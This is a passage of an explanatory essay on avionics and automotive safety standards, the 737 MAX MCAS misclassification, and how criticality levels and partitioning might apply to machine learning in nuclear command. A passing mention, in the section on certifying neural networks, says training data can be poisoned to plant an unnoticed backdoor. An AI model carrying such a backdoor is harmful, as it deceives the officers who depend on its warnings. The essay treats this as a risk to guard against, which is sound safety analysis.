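# Criticality levels and partitioning in avionics and automotive safety standards as templates for AI in nuclear command systems

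## Why safety engineers rank software and keep it apart

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people. Aircraft makers, car makers and their regulators have spent decades working out how to build it. Nobody can afford to develop every program in a vehicle with the same care, so under their standards engineers spend most of the effort on the functions whose failure would do the most harm, and they stop the other programs from interfering with those functions.

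In recent years, US military officials have proposed machine learning for parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to warn of attack, decide on a response and transmit orders. Depending on the part, a fault could be a nuisance or could help start a war. The aviation and automotive standards are therefore an obvious place to look for a template, although engineers wrote them for aircraft and cars in everyday use, where conditions are far better known than those of a nuclear attack.

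### Two programs on one computer

An airliner might use one computer to run both the program that moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail and the program that dims the cabin lights and handles passengers' call buttons. Sharing a computer saves weight, wiring and power. But a wrong command to the elevator, a control surface on the tail, can destroy the aircraft, which is far more serious than the inconvenience of a wrong command to one passenger's reading lamp.

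Engineers first rank the aircraft's functions by asking what would happen if each one stopped working and, separately, what would happen if it kept working but gave wrong results. The worst effect on the aircraft and the people in it determines the function's criticality level. In DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, the levels run from A (strictest) to E. The level determines how much evidence the developer must produce, including how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. Developers cannot assign a lower level because a program is short or because they think a failure is unlikely.

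Ranking programs does not by itself make it safe for them to share a computer. Suppose a bug in the cabin-lighting program overwrites the memory where the flight-control program keeps its airspeed reading. The lighting program has then caused a flight-control failure, and its level should reflect that. If nothing separates the two programs, the lighting program has to be developed to flight-control standards, at the airline's expense.

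Partitioning lets the cabin program keep its low criticality level while sharing a computer with the flight-control program. The operating system, with support from the hardware, confines each program to its own region of memory and gives it fixed turns on the processor, as the industry specification ARINC 653 sets out. If the cabin program crashes or runs in an endless loop, the flight-control program still has its memory and its turns. However, a partition cannot check whether the data a program sends through a permitted channel is correct. If the cabin program also reports the number of passengers, and the flight-control program uses that number to estimate the aircraft's weight, a wrong count will still get through and make the estimate wrong.

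Engineers can also accept a lower level for one component if an independent component guards against its errors. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, calls this decomposition. For example, two different sensors might measure the position of the accelerator pedal, with the car responding only when they agree. Or a small, carefully verified runtime monitor might check a complicated controller and switch to a simple fallback when the controller exceeds a limit. In both designs, the dangerous result occurs only if two things fail at the same time.

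Some invented numbers show how much depends on independence. If each of two components fails once in 1,000 uses, and the failures have nothing to do with each other, both fail together about once in a million uses. Now suppose that one in every hundred of those failures comes from a cause that hits both components, such as a shared power supply or a mistake in a shared specification. Joint failures then occur about eleven times in a million uses. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and software is especially prone to it, because two copies of the same program get the same input wrong every time. (The levels in the standards are not themselves probabilities. The standards assign them by rule, but the reasoning behind the rules is similar.)

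### The parts of nuclear command

American doctrine sets two competing aims for NC3. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes positive control as ensuring that the forces can always carry out an order exactly as given, and negative control as ensuring that nobody can use a weapon without the president's explicit authorization. A safety engineer would see two kinds of failure, a weapon that does not respond to a valid order and a weapon that goes off without one. Measures to prevent one can make the other more likely.

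The system that serves these aims is large and old. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite estimates of more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, most of which support conventional operations as well. Four tasks are enough to sort the software:

- Warning: satellites and radars detect launches, and crews judge whether an attack is under way.
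- Decision support: computers and staff combine the reports into one picture and prepare options for the president.
- Order transmission: communication links carry an authenticated order to bombers, submarines and missile crews.
- Weapon control: devices and procedures keep each weapon inert until a valid order arrives, and ready it afterwards.

These tasks feed one another. In Saltini and colleagues' simplified sequence, a detected launch goes to decision support for analysis, and the results of both then change the priorities on the target list. An error in warning would therefore reach the later stages through permitted channels, as the wrong passenger count does in the airliner. Most NC3 systems also have a double use, which makes them harder to rank. A radio link that carries both routine traffic and nuclear orders would need the criticality level of its nuclear function, even on days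 when it carries only routine traffic.

Most public proposals for machine learning concern warning and decision support. Saltini and colleagues expect it to merge data from different kinds of sensor, reduce false positives and help tell real warheads from decoys. They treat targeting as a secondary application, in which software would reorder target lists as new intelligence came in. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* says early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. On decision support, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in November 2024 that he would like to bring the president options within a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours.

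TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports Cotton's remarks and a panel discussion among Air Force and Space Force officers. One of them, Major General Ty Neuman, wanted AI to choose the fastest and most secure path for an order from the president to the forces, because a human operator could not tell which of many signals an enemy had compromised. He also wanted a human in the loop, because corrupted data would corrupt the output. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because an operator who cannot judge which path is safe is poorly placed to catch a bad choice. Colonel Ryan Rose suggested more modest uses, such as predicting maintenance needs and spotting trends in cybersecurity data. None of the officers TWZ quotes proposed machine learning for weapon control, and Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara stressed that the president would always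 decide whether to use a weapon.

Analysts disagree about how far this has gone. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that cutting-edge AI has begun to be integrated. Part of their evidence is OpenAI and Anthropic's work with the US nuclear laboratories and the agency that oversees them, but that work is research and risk evaluation rather than use in a warning centre. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), think the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though they mention continuing work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity. The public evidence fits Scharre and Depp's view better, but it could be a poor guide because much of the relevant work is secret.

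### Law and policy on human control

Section 1638 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, the annual defence policy law, is a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It names the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of messages from command authorities and the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision, but it does not list warning.

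Strategic Command's declared policy is broader. In a March 2025 statement to the Senate, which Hays quotes, Cotton promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends that promise to warning and decision support. There is also some international agreement on the principle. Scharre and Depp point out that China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

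In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) changed presidential policy on military AI. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the memorandum replaced the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI in a way that removed the human from decisions about using nuclear weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, Defense Department policy also contains the prohibition, and a bill by Senator Adam Schiff would write it into law.

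The department's general rule for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is looser. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean manual control. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites the Congressional Research Service's interpretation that a person may assess the situation, decide to deploy a weapon and then let it operate by itself. The legal-news site Mondaq expected NSPM-11 to lead to an early revision of the directive.

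Congress is considering a firmer prohibition. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June 2026, would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft omits the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. In July 2026 Basumallik and colleagues described negotiations on the bill as still under way. Even if Congress passes the clause unchanged, software for warning and decision support would seem to remain lawful, because it does not make the decision to launch.

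Most of these texts concern who makes the decision. They give little guidance on how well developers must build the software that informs the president of what is happening. In aviation, criticality levels set those requirements. Congress took one step in this direction with Section 1533 of the act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Defense Department to create a common framework for assessing its AI models, with levels of assessment that depend on the risk of each use. Basumallik and colleagues note that the act leaves "use case-based risk" undefined, that the framework is not due until June 2027, and that the duty to assess covers "major" systems, which the act defines as those with at least 500 users a year in the department. An aviation regulator would find that test odd, because a warning display that only a few dozen officers see could fall below the threshold, although an error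 on it might matter more than an error in an office tool with 100,000 users.

### Why a trained network is hard to certify

In conventional safety-critical software, every line of code has a documented reason. Engineers break each requirement for the whole system into detailed software requirements, write code to meet each one, and test the code against it. A reviewer can trace any line back to the system requirement it supports. The developer must justify or remove any code that doesn't trace back to a requirement.

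A neural network breaks this chain in the middle. It is a long series of multiplications and additions, and its behaviour depends on the numbers it multiplies by, called weights. A training program, not an engineer, sets the weights. It feeds the network labelled examples, measures how wrong the answers are, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands or millions of times. The code that performs the arithmetic is short, and a reviewer can trace it in the usual way, but no written requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.31 rather than 0.29, and no reviewer can say what would go wrong if it changed.

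Testing is also somewhat less effective for the same reason. In ordinary code, different inputs take different branches, so engineers can measure how much of the program their tests have reached. A simple neural network performs the same operations on every input, so engineers may run every line of its code in a single test and still learn almost nothing about how it will handle the next input. The Federation of American Scientists warns that an attacker can also plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data, and that it can go unnoticed because large models are opaque.

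Ranking and partitioning still work fairly well for neural networks. The harm from a wrong output does not depend on how the developer produced the software, and an operating system can confine a network's memory and processor time like those of any other program. But a high rank can require evidence that the developer cannot supply in the usual form. Decomposition could help by having an independent component guard the network, but a second network trained on the same examples may well miss the same cases.

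### The warning classifier

These difficulties are easier to examine in an invented system, a neural network called the warning classifier that assesses possible missile launches. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and conventional software joins successive detections into a track, a record of where a hot object was at each moment and how brightly it shone. The classifier takes one track at a time and produces a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the track is to be a real launch. A space rocket should also score high, because the score concerns only whether something was launched. Other systems and people assess where it is going and why.

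A warning crew, a small team of officers on duty around the clock, reads the score on a screen beside the track. They compare it with radar and other reports and tell their superiors how confident they are that an attack is under way. The classifier is not connected to any weapon or to the links that carry orders.

The classifier can make two errors that matter. A false alarm is a high score for something that is not a missile, such as sunlight reflecting off cloud or a faulty detector. A missed attack is a low score for a real missile, perhaps because its exhaust or path resembles nothing in the training data. The crew can trade one error for the other by changing which scores they treat as serious, but reducing both at once requires a better classifier. If they act on every score above 0.5, they will catch more missiles but also have more false alarms than if they wait for 0.9.

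A president would have tens of minutes at best to choose a response, according to TWZ, and a false alarm uses up some of that time on an attack that does not exist. In the worst case, it contributes to a decision to launch. A missed attack delays the warning until radar or some other source detects the missiles, and the president may lose the chance to respond before they land.

How high the classifier should rank depends on what stands between its score and the president's decision. If the officers form their own view from radar and other reports, a bad score does serious harm only when their judgment also fails. An engineer could then argue for a lower level by decomposition, with the officers as the independent element. That argument fails if the officers rely on the score, because they are no longer independent. The Federation of American Scientists lists this tendency, automation bias,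 among the main hazards of AI in nuclear command and warns that it can reduce a decision-maker to an observer. An officer who sees a score of 0.97 before looking at an ambiguous radar return may interpret the return differently, so the same error can affect both the classifier and the officer meant to check it, even though a human is still in the loop.

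## How DO-178C sets a software level, and how the 737 MAX was misclassified

The right level for the warning classifier depends on whether its crew can be trusted to catch a wrong score. Aircraft makers must answer the same question about pilots before they write any software. They record the answer in a hazard assessment, which sets the software's level under DO-178C. Boeing's answer was wrong for one function of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The investigations publicly documented in detail how an assumption about pilots had lowered the function's classification.

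### From a hazard to a level

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers consider how an aircraft's functions could fail, including by stopping, giving wrong results or operating at the wrong moment. They sort these failure conditions into five categories by severity. Each category has its own design assurance level (DAL), as *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains. Software takes the level of the worst failure condition it could cause, unless the system's architecture justifies a lower one. Programmers therefore get the level from the system's safety assessment, as Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* notes.

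Each level has a list of objectives, such as showing that the code meets its requirements. The developer must meet some of them "with independence", meaning that someone other than the author must check the work.

| Level | Failure condition | Worst effect | Objectives | With independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 33 | Statement, decision, and modified condition/decision |
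| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few occupants, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | 69 | 21 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | Much heavier workload or much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 62 | 8 | Statement |
| D | Minor | Slightly heavier workload or smaller margins | 26 | 5 | None |
| E | No safety effect | None | 0 | 0 | None |

The independence counts come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools. Other published counts are 30, 18, 5 and 2. The difference is three at every level, so it probably reflects different ways of counting the same requirements.

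Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but one of them requires the most demanding form of test coverage. The number of objectives drops most between levels C and D. At level D the developer tests the program against its top-level requirements, and nobody has to review the code.

### Coverage on one line of logic

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Under DO-178C, engineers write their tests from the requirements and then check which parts of the code those tests reached. If the tests missed a part, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

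The 737 MAX function behind the accidents, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), provides a convenient example. In simplified form, its rule was to push the aircraft's nose down if the autopilot was off, and the wing flaps were up, and the measured angle of attack was too high. (The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too high, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls.) Four tests of that rule are enough to show all three kinds of coverage:

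| Test | Autopilot off | Flaps up | Angle too high | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Push the nose down |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Do nothing |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Do nothing |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Do nothing |

Level C requires statement coverage, which means that every instruction has run at least once. Test 1 achieves this alone, because it reaches the instruction that moves the nose. Level B adds decision coverage, which means that the rule as a whole has come out both true and false, so test 1 and any one of the others are enough. Only level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, for which the tester must show that each condition can change the result by itself. That takes all four tests. A rule with ten conditions would need at least 11 tests, far fewer than the 1,024 needed to try every combination.

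Suppose a programmer types "or" instead of the last "and". The faulty program pushes the nose down whenever the autopilot is off and the flaps are up, whatever the angle. Test 1 still gives the right result, and so does a test in which all three conditions are false. Those two tests achieve full decision coverage, so the tester could stop there and miss the mistake, which Test 4 exposes.

None of these tests would have exposed the flaw in MCAS. If a broken sensor reports an angle that is far too high, the program is in the same situation as in test 1, and pushing the nose down is correct under its rule. The rule did not require it to compare the reading with that of the second sensor, on the other side of the aircraft.

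A level therefore indicates how carefully the developer built the software and checked it against its requirements, but it is not evidence that the requirements are right. DO-178C does not explain why meeting its objectives should make an aircraft safe. A research report for the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reconstructs the standard's "implicit assurance case" level by level.

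The standard does not give software a failure rate either. The rates that Rapita prints beside the levels, from one in a billion for level A to one in 100,000 for level C, are limits on how often the failure condition may occur per hour of flight, though readers easily mistake them for properties of the code. Engineers use the failure rates of physical parts to show that a system meets these limits. Software does not wear out. A bug produces the same wrong result every time the same circumstances arise, and a developer can meet all 71 objectives without measuring how often those circumstances will arise.

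### How Boeing classified MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and at a high angle of attack the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up. Boeing added MCAS to counter this. MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, the large surface on the tail. Pilots normally adjust the stabilizer to balance, or "trim", the aircraft so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

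Boeing assigned different classes to different failures of MCAS. It rated the loss of MCAS as minor, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The dangerous failure was MCAS moving the stabilizer when it should not. Boeing rated this failure as major in normal flight, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which reviewed Boeing's safety analysis. In Boeing's analysis, "major" meant that the failure should be rare and could make the aircraft harder to control, reduce its backup systems or give the crew more work.

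Boeing rated an MCAS failure as hazardous if it happened in a less usual part of the aircraft's range of speeds and manoeuvres. That rating limited the probability of such a failure to one in ten million. The analysis assumed that the aircraft would be in this part of the range only one-thousandth of the time, so MCAS itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 and still meet the limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and did not belong in a safety calculation.

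The "major" rating in normal flight depended on Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would easily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabilizer and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. They would also immediately trim away any heavy force on the column and, if the movement continued, carry out the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes switching off the stabilizer's electric motor and then trimming the aircraft by hand. Boeing told the NTSB that it made the same assumptions for all its models. The NTSB found them consistent with FAA regulations and guidance, which therefore shared the weakness.

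### The four-second pilot

Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait before correcting a deliberately introduced fault, to allow for an ordinary pilot's delay. The usual allowance is one second to recognise the fault and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to use this waiting time as a prediction of how airline pilots would respond. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, or a little over one degree in four seconds. Boeing expected a pilot to overcome that much movement without difficulty.

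The panel found no studies that supported the four seconds. It traced the three-second reaction time to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming and what to do about it. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer to recognize and react to an event than the guidance allows, even when they expected it.

Boeing had contrary evidence of its own. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and concluded that the result could be "catastrophic". In a November 2012 email described by Fortune (2020), a Boeing employee asked whether the risk rating should be raised. Boeing eventually settled on a response time of four seconds, which Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* gives as one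 of the reasons for the "major" rating. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the slow response. The record of a U.S. House hearing includes a slide labelled "10 seconds catastrophic", based on a 2018 Boeing document dated four and a half months before the first crash.

A hazard class is supposed to reflect the worst credible outcome, so one pilot's slow response is relevant even though it does not show how long pilots usually take. A professional test pilot in a simulator is also unlikely to be among the slowest people who will ever fly the aircraft.

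### A more powerful function in the same class

In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds because test pilots disliked how the aircraft handled close to a stall. The change raised the maximum distance MCAS could move the stabilizer from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure produced after an 18-month investigation.

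The change made the pilots' reaction time far more important. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would have reached the old limit in just over two seconds, before the four-second pilot had done anything, and stopped there. Reaching the new limit took more than nine seconds. A pilot who responded after four seconds would face about 1.1 degrees of unwanted movement, and one who took ten would face all 2.5. (One degree matters more at high speed than at low speed, which may be why Boeing regarded the original high-speed case as the critical one.)

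The NTSB reports that pilots evaluated the new version in a motion simulator and left its class unchanged. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no safety analysis of the software for any revision of its requirements after Revision C, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

According to AirlineRatings, Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing had never simulated the full 2.5 degrees at low speed or a series of false activations. This is consistent with the NTSB's account only if the motion simulator evaluation did not reach the full movement, and the published accounts do not establish whether it did.

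MCAS also took its angle of attack from a single sensor at a time. The House committee compared it unfavourably with the version Boeing had earlier fitted to the Air Force's KC-46 tanker, which used at least two sensors. The tanker's MCAS could move the stabilizer only once per activation and with limited power, and the pilot could turn it off by pulling back on the stick. Boeing's engineers nevertheless told the Joint Authorities Technical Review that they had not seen MCAS on the MAX as new, partly because the tanker already had it. Indonesia's investigators also criticised the dependence on one sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

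Boeing's analysis of combined failures took the worst case for the two angle-of-attack sensors, in which one gives no reading and the other gives a false one. Boeing had already rated that combination as catastrophic, so it reasoned that nothing could be worse and did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore did not examine the effect of a single false reading, which was less severe before MCAS and much more likely than the combination.

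### What happened in the cockpits

On both accident flights, the left sensor's angle-of-attack reading was too high, by about 20 degrees on Lion Air flight 610 and by 59 degrees on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The false readings triggered MCAS and several alarms. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the displays showed that the left and right readings for speed and altitude differed.

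In Boeing's simulator tests, the testers moved the stabilizer directly, without simulating a false sensor reading, so the pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn with no other alarm to distract them. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots' response.

The best evidence of how long a competent crew needs to stop a runaway stabilizer is probably the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, made by a different crew the day before the crash. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, includes the timings. The first officer had already complained that the column was heavy when the captain radioed an urgency message at 14:25:46. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat had warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain saw the stabilizer move by itself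 three times before he treated it as a runaway and switched off the motor. The flight recorder shows the movement stopping at 14:28:08, which was 2 minutes and 22 seconds after the radio call, compared with the assumed four seconds.

This crew landed safely, so a slow diagnosis was not always fatal. Pilots could reverse each MCAS movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. Boeing had concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would restore the trim each time. On the accident flight the next morning, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered every movement but did not fully reverse the last few.

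Nine days after that crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring the aircraft's operators to revise their flight manuals to warn pilots about the effects of a false sensor reading and emphasise the switches that cut off the motor. The fix again relied on the pilots, and in the Ethiopian crash recognising the problem was not enough, because the remedy had become hard to carry out. The crew appear to have used the switches after the second activation, as instructed, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. With the motor off, they could restore the trim only by turning a wheel by hand, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the force this takes rises with speed and the amount of mistrim. The recorded data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS then moved the stabilizer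 once more, and the nose dropped.

### Why nobody caught the mistake

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation "major" because it assumed that pilots would respond in time, and that rating helped to keep the assumption from being tested. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian finding that the rating did not require Boeing to carry out two of the more rigorous forms of analysis, which are compulsory only for hazardous and catastrophic failures. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers go through the parts one by one and ask what happens when each fails. In a fault tree analysis, they start from the dangerous event and work back to every combination of failures that could produce it. A fault tree for an unwanted MCAS activation would very likely have shown that one broken sensor was enough to cause it.

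The lower profile also reduced the FAA's involvement. The FAA at first kept the right to approve the stabilizer's safety analysis, but the House committee found that the agency handed this task to Boeing's own certification staff in December 2016. Boeing had about 1,500 such staff, and the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, 24 of them engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

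However, a higher class might not have prevented the accidents. Boeing did rate one MCAS failure as hazardous, but used a questionable probability to meet the stricter limit. It had also classed a sensor failure as catastrophic, and that did not prompt a new analysis. A stricter software level alone would have helped even less, because the investigators blamed the design and its assumptions, and at level A Boeing would have tested the same faulty requirement more thoroughly. A higher class would have helped mainly if it had made engineers draw the fault tree and question the four-second assumption.

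After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed the certification of MCAS and, in a draft seen by the House committee, identified no "noncompliances". The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded more generally that complying with every regulation does not guarantee safety. It advised the FAA to re-examine every "major" hazard that depends on crew action, to see whether it could be catastrophic. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots.

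The first two safety issues listed in the FAA's (2021) review of the redesigned aircraft were MCAS's use of a single sensor and its repeated commands. The new version compares both sensors and activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, so pilots have fewer malfunctions to catch.

### The class of the warning classifier

The categories describe harm to an aircraft, so a nuclear safety authority would need its own. Suppose it counts a failure as catastrophic if it could contribute to a launch in response to an attack that is not happening, and as major if it only gives the warning crew more work and less time. A false score of 0.97 could then belong in either category. If the officers recognise it as false in the few minutes they have, it is major, and the classifier belongs at level C. If they accept it and report an attack with high confidence, it is potentially catastrophic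 and the classifier belongs at level A. The network is identical in both cases. (Structural coverage says little about a neural network at any level, which is a separate difficulty.)

The officers are in some ways worse off than the MAX pilots. When MCAS activated, a wheel turned beside the pilots' knees and the column became heavier, so they had physical signs that something was wrong, even if they took minutes to interpret them. A false score looks the same as a true one. The officers can tell that a score is false only from other evidence, and radar may not detect the supposed missiles until much of the available time has gone.

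An authority that wanted to rely on the crew could measure how often they catch false scores, but the MAX shows how easily such a test can mislead. Officers who know that an exercise is about false scores are like a test pilot who knows which fault is coming. A fair drill would come unannounced during an ordinary shift. It would start from the cause of the error, such as a failing satellite detector, and reproduce all the fault's other effects, including a corrupted track on the screen and urgent calls from other command centres. Even a perfect record could mislead, because crews who miss 3 in every 100 false scores would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing 100 independent drills without a miss.

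The assessment would also have to be repeated whenever the classifier's role grew. Suppose that, after it enters service, the operators ask for a less cluttered screen and the developer hides every track that scores below 0.1. The network has not changed, and the new code is a single comparison that would pass any coverage test. But if a real missile scores 0.05, the officers no longer see its track. Any class assigned on the assumption that they would catch a missed attack is then wrong, just as Boeing's rating was out of date once MCAS could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees.

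The Joint Authorities Technical Review's advice suggests a cautious rule, which is to classify each error first as if the crew did nothing, and to lower the class only if realistic drills support doing so. Under that rule, the classifier would start at level A. Its developer would have a strong incentive to argue for level C on the grounds that the officers would catch its errors, because much of the evidence level A requires can't be produced for a neural network.

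## ARINC 653: confining programs on a shared flight computer

A developer who cannot produce level A evidence for the warning classifier can still use partitioning to stop it from damaging other programs on the same computer. Those programs would then keep their own levels and evidence. Partitioning would not lower the classifier's level, because a wrong score does the same harm whichever computer it comes from. Avionics engineers came to depend on partitioning when they began moving functions that had always run on separate computers onto shared ones.

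### From separate computers to a shared one

In the 1990s most airliners still had separate computer systems for the autopilot, the autothrottle (which controls engine power), flight management, and other functions. The great advantage of this "federated" design, according to Rushby's NASA report *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999), is that a fault in one function rarely spreads to another, because the functions share almost nothing except the data they exchange.

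The design needed a lot of hardware. A large airliner could have as many as 50 processors among its major functions, partly because critical functions needed redundant copies, typically four or more for the primary flight controls and three for the autopilot. One failed processor could still prevent take-off, because a spare in one function could not replace a processor in another. Separating the functions also made the aircraft harder to control. Engine power and pitch affect each other, but the autothrottle controlled power and the autopilot controlled pitch, so each kept disturbing the other.

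Integrated modular avionics (IMA) replaces many of these computers with a shared one, which has internal copies that protect against hardware failure. *Safety Critical Software Development for Integrated Modular Avionics* (2023), a white paper promoting the operating system VxWorks 653, lists the Boeing 787's Common Core System and the Airbus A330 tanker among the projects that have chosen VxWorks 653.

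When programs share a computer, a faulty one could overwrite another program's memory, monopolise the processor, or send commands to equipment that another program controls. The other programs can do very little to protect themselves, since they run on the same machine. The alternative to partitioning is to develop every program to the level of the most critical one. Rushby points out that this can make an aircraft less safe, because it discourages useful extras such as continuous self-tests and advisory messages to the pilot.

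### Rushby's criterion

Rushby judges partitioning against the design it replaces. His "Gold Standard" requires a partitioned computer to contain faults as well as an ideal system in which every program has its own processor and devices, and every message travels on its own wire.

No such ideal system exists, so a developer cannot run a program on it and compare the results. Rushby therefore gives a second version, in which the software in one partition must not affect the behaviour or performance of the software in the others. If this criterion holds, a program tested on the real computer with the other partitions empty will run the same way when they are full. Performance matters because a flight-control program that produces the right answer too late has failed.

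The second version has to account for the data that programs on an aircraft exchange. A display unaffected by the airspeed program could not show airspeed, so "unaffected" has to allow the messages the designers intended and rule out every other influence. The first version handles this more naturally, because separate computers also send each other messages.

Rushby advises partitioning even between two programs that both meet level A. Showing that a program has no unintended effects on other programs is much harder than showing that it does its own job, and a fault that damages another program may leave the faulty one working normally.

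### How ARINC 653 confines a program

*Avionics Application Software Standard Interface* (2005), from ARINC, the airline-owned company behind the standard, defines how programs and the operating system interact. This early edition of the standard's main part describes the basic mechanisms.

**Memory.** The processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode, in which hardware called the memory management unit checks every memory address a program uses against that program's table. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can change the tables. ARINC 653 allows at most one partition to write to any given area of memory. The processor reaches many devices through memory addresses, so the same tables can keep a program from using another program's devices.

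When several programs need to command the same device, Rushby recommends giving control of the device to a separate partition that checks their commands. The Clementine spacecraft had no such protection. According to Rushby, a software fault sent garbage along a shared data line, and a device interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit.

The system integrator, the company that assembles the programs into a working system, divides a fixed period of processor time, called the major time frame, into windows and assigns them to the partitions. This schedule repeats for as long as the computer runs. Partitions have no priorities, so a program cannot get extra time by marking its work urgent. Within its window, a partition can run its tasks in order of priority. When the window ends, a timer interrupts the program, and the kernel saves the processor's state and loads the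 state of the next program.

A program can also lose time inside its window, if the processor stops to deal with another program's device or if a data transfer for another program slows down the memory. Rushby concluded that under a fixed schedule the kernel should prevent both. (He assumed that programs take turns on one processor, which is no longer true of chips with several cores.)

**Messages.** Partitions communicate only through ports, and each channel connects one sending port to one or more receiving ports. A sampling port keeps only the latest message, which suits a changing quantity such as airspeed. A queuing port keeps messages in order until the receiver reads them, which suits separate events such as alerts. Queues have a fixed length, so programs have to handle a full queue. ARINC warns that if a program neglects its other work while waiting for a message that never comes,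 the fault has effectively spread across the partition boundary.

**Faults.** The operating system's health monitor responds to errors, classifying each as a task, partition or whole-computer error. The programmer writes the response to errors in a task, and the integrator decides when to restart a partition, shut it down or stop the whole computer.

The integrator records the windows, memory areas, channels and health-monitor responses in configuration tables before the system runs, and the programs cannot rewrite them. This makes the computer predictable, but a mistake in a table can undo the protection. For example, if a table wrongly gives two programs write access to the same memory area, the hardware will let both write there.

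### Three faults in a 100-millisecond schedule

Suppose a warning centre runs the classifier on a computer of this kind, with the following schedule.

| Window | Partition | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 ms | Tracks | Joins satellite detections into tracks |
| 30–60 ms | Classifier | Scores each track |
| 60–80 ms | Display | Draws the tracks and scores for the crew |
| 80–95 ms | Radar | Processes radar reports |
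| 95–100 ms | None | Spare |

The classifier normally needs 22 milliseconds. It finishes at 52, and the display program reads the new scores at 60.

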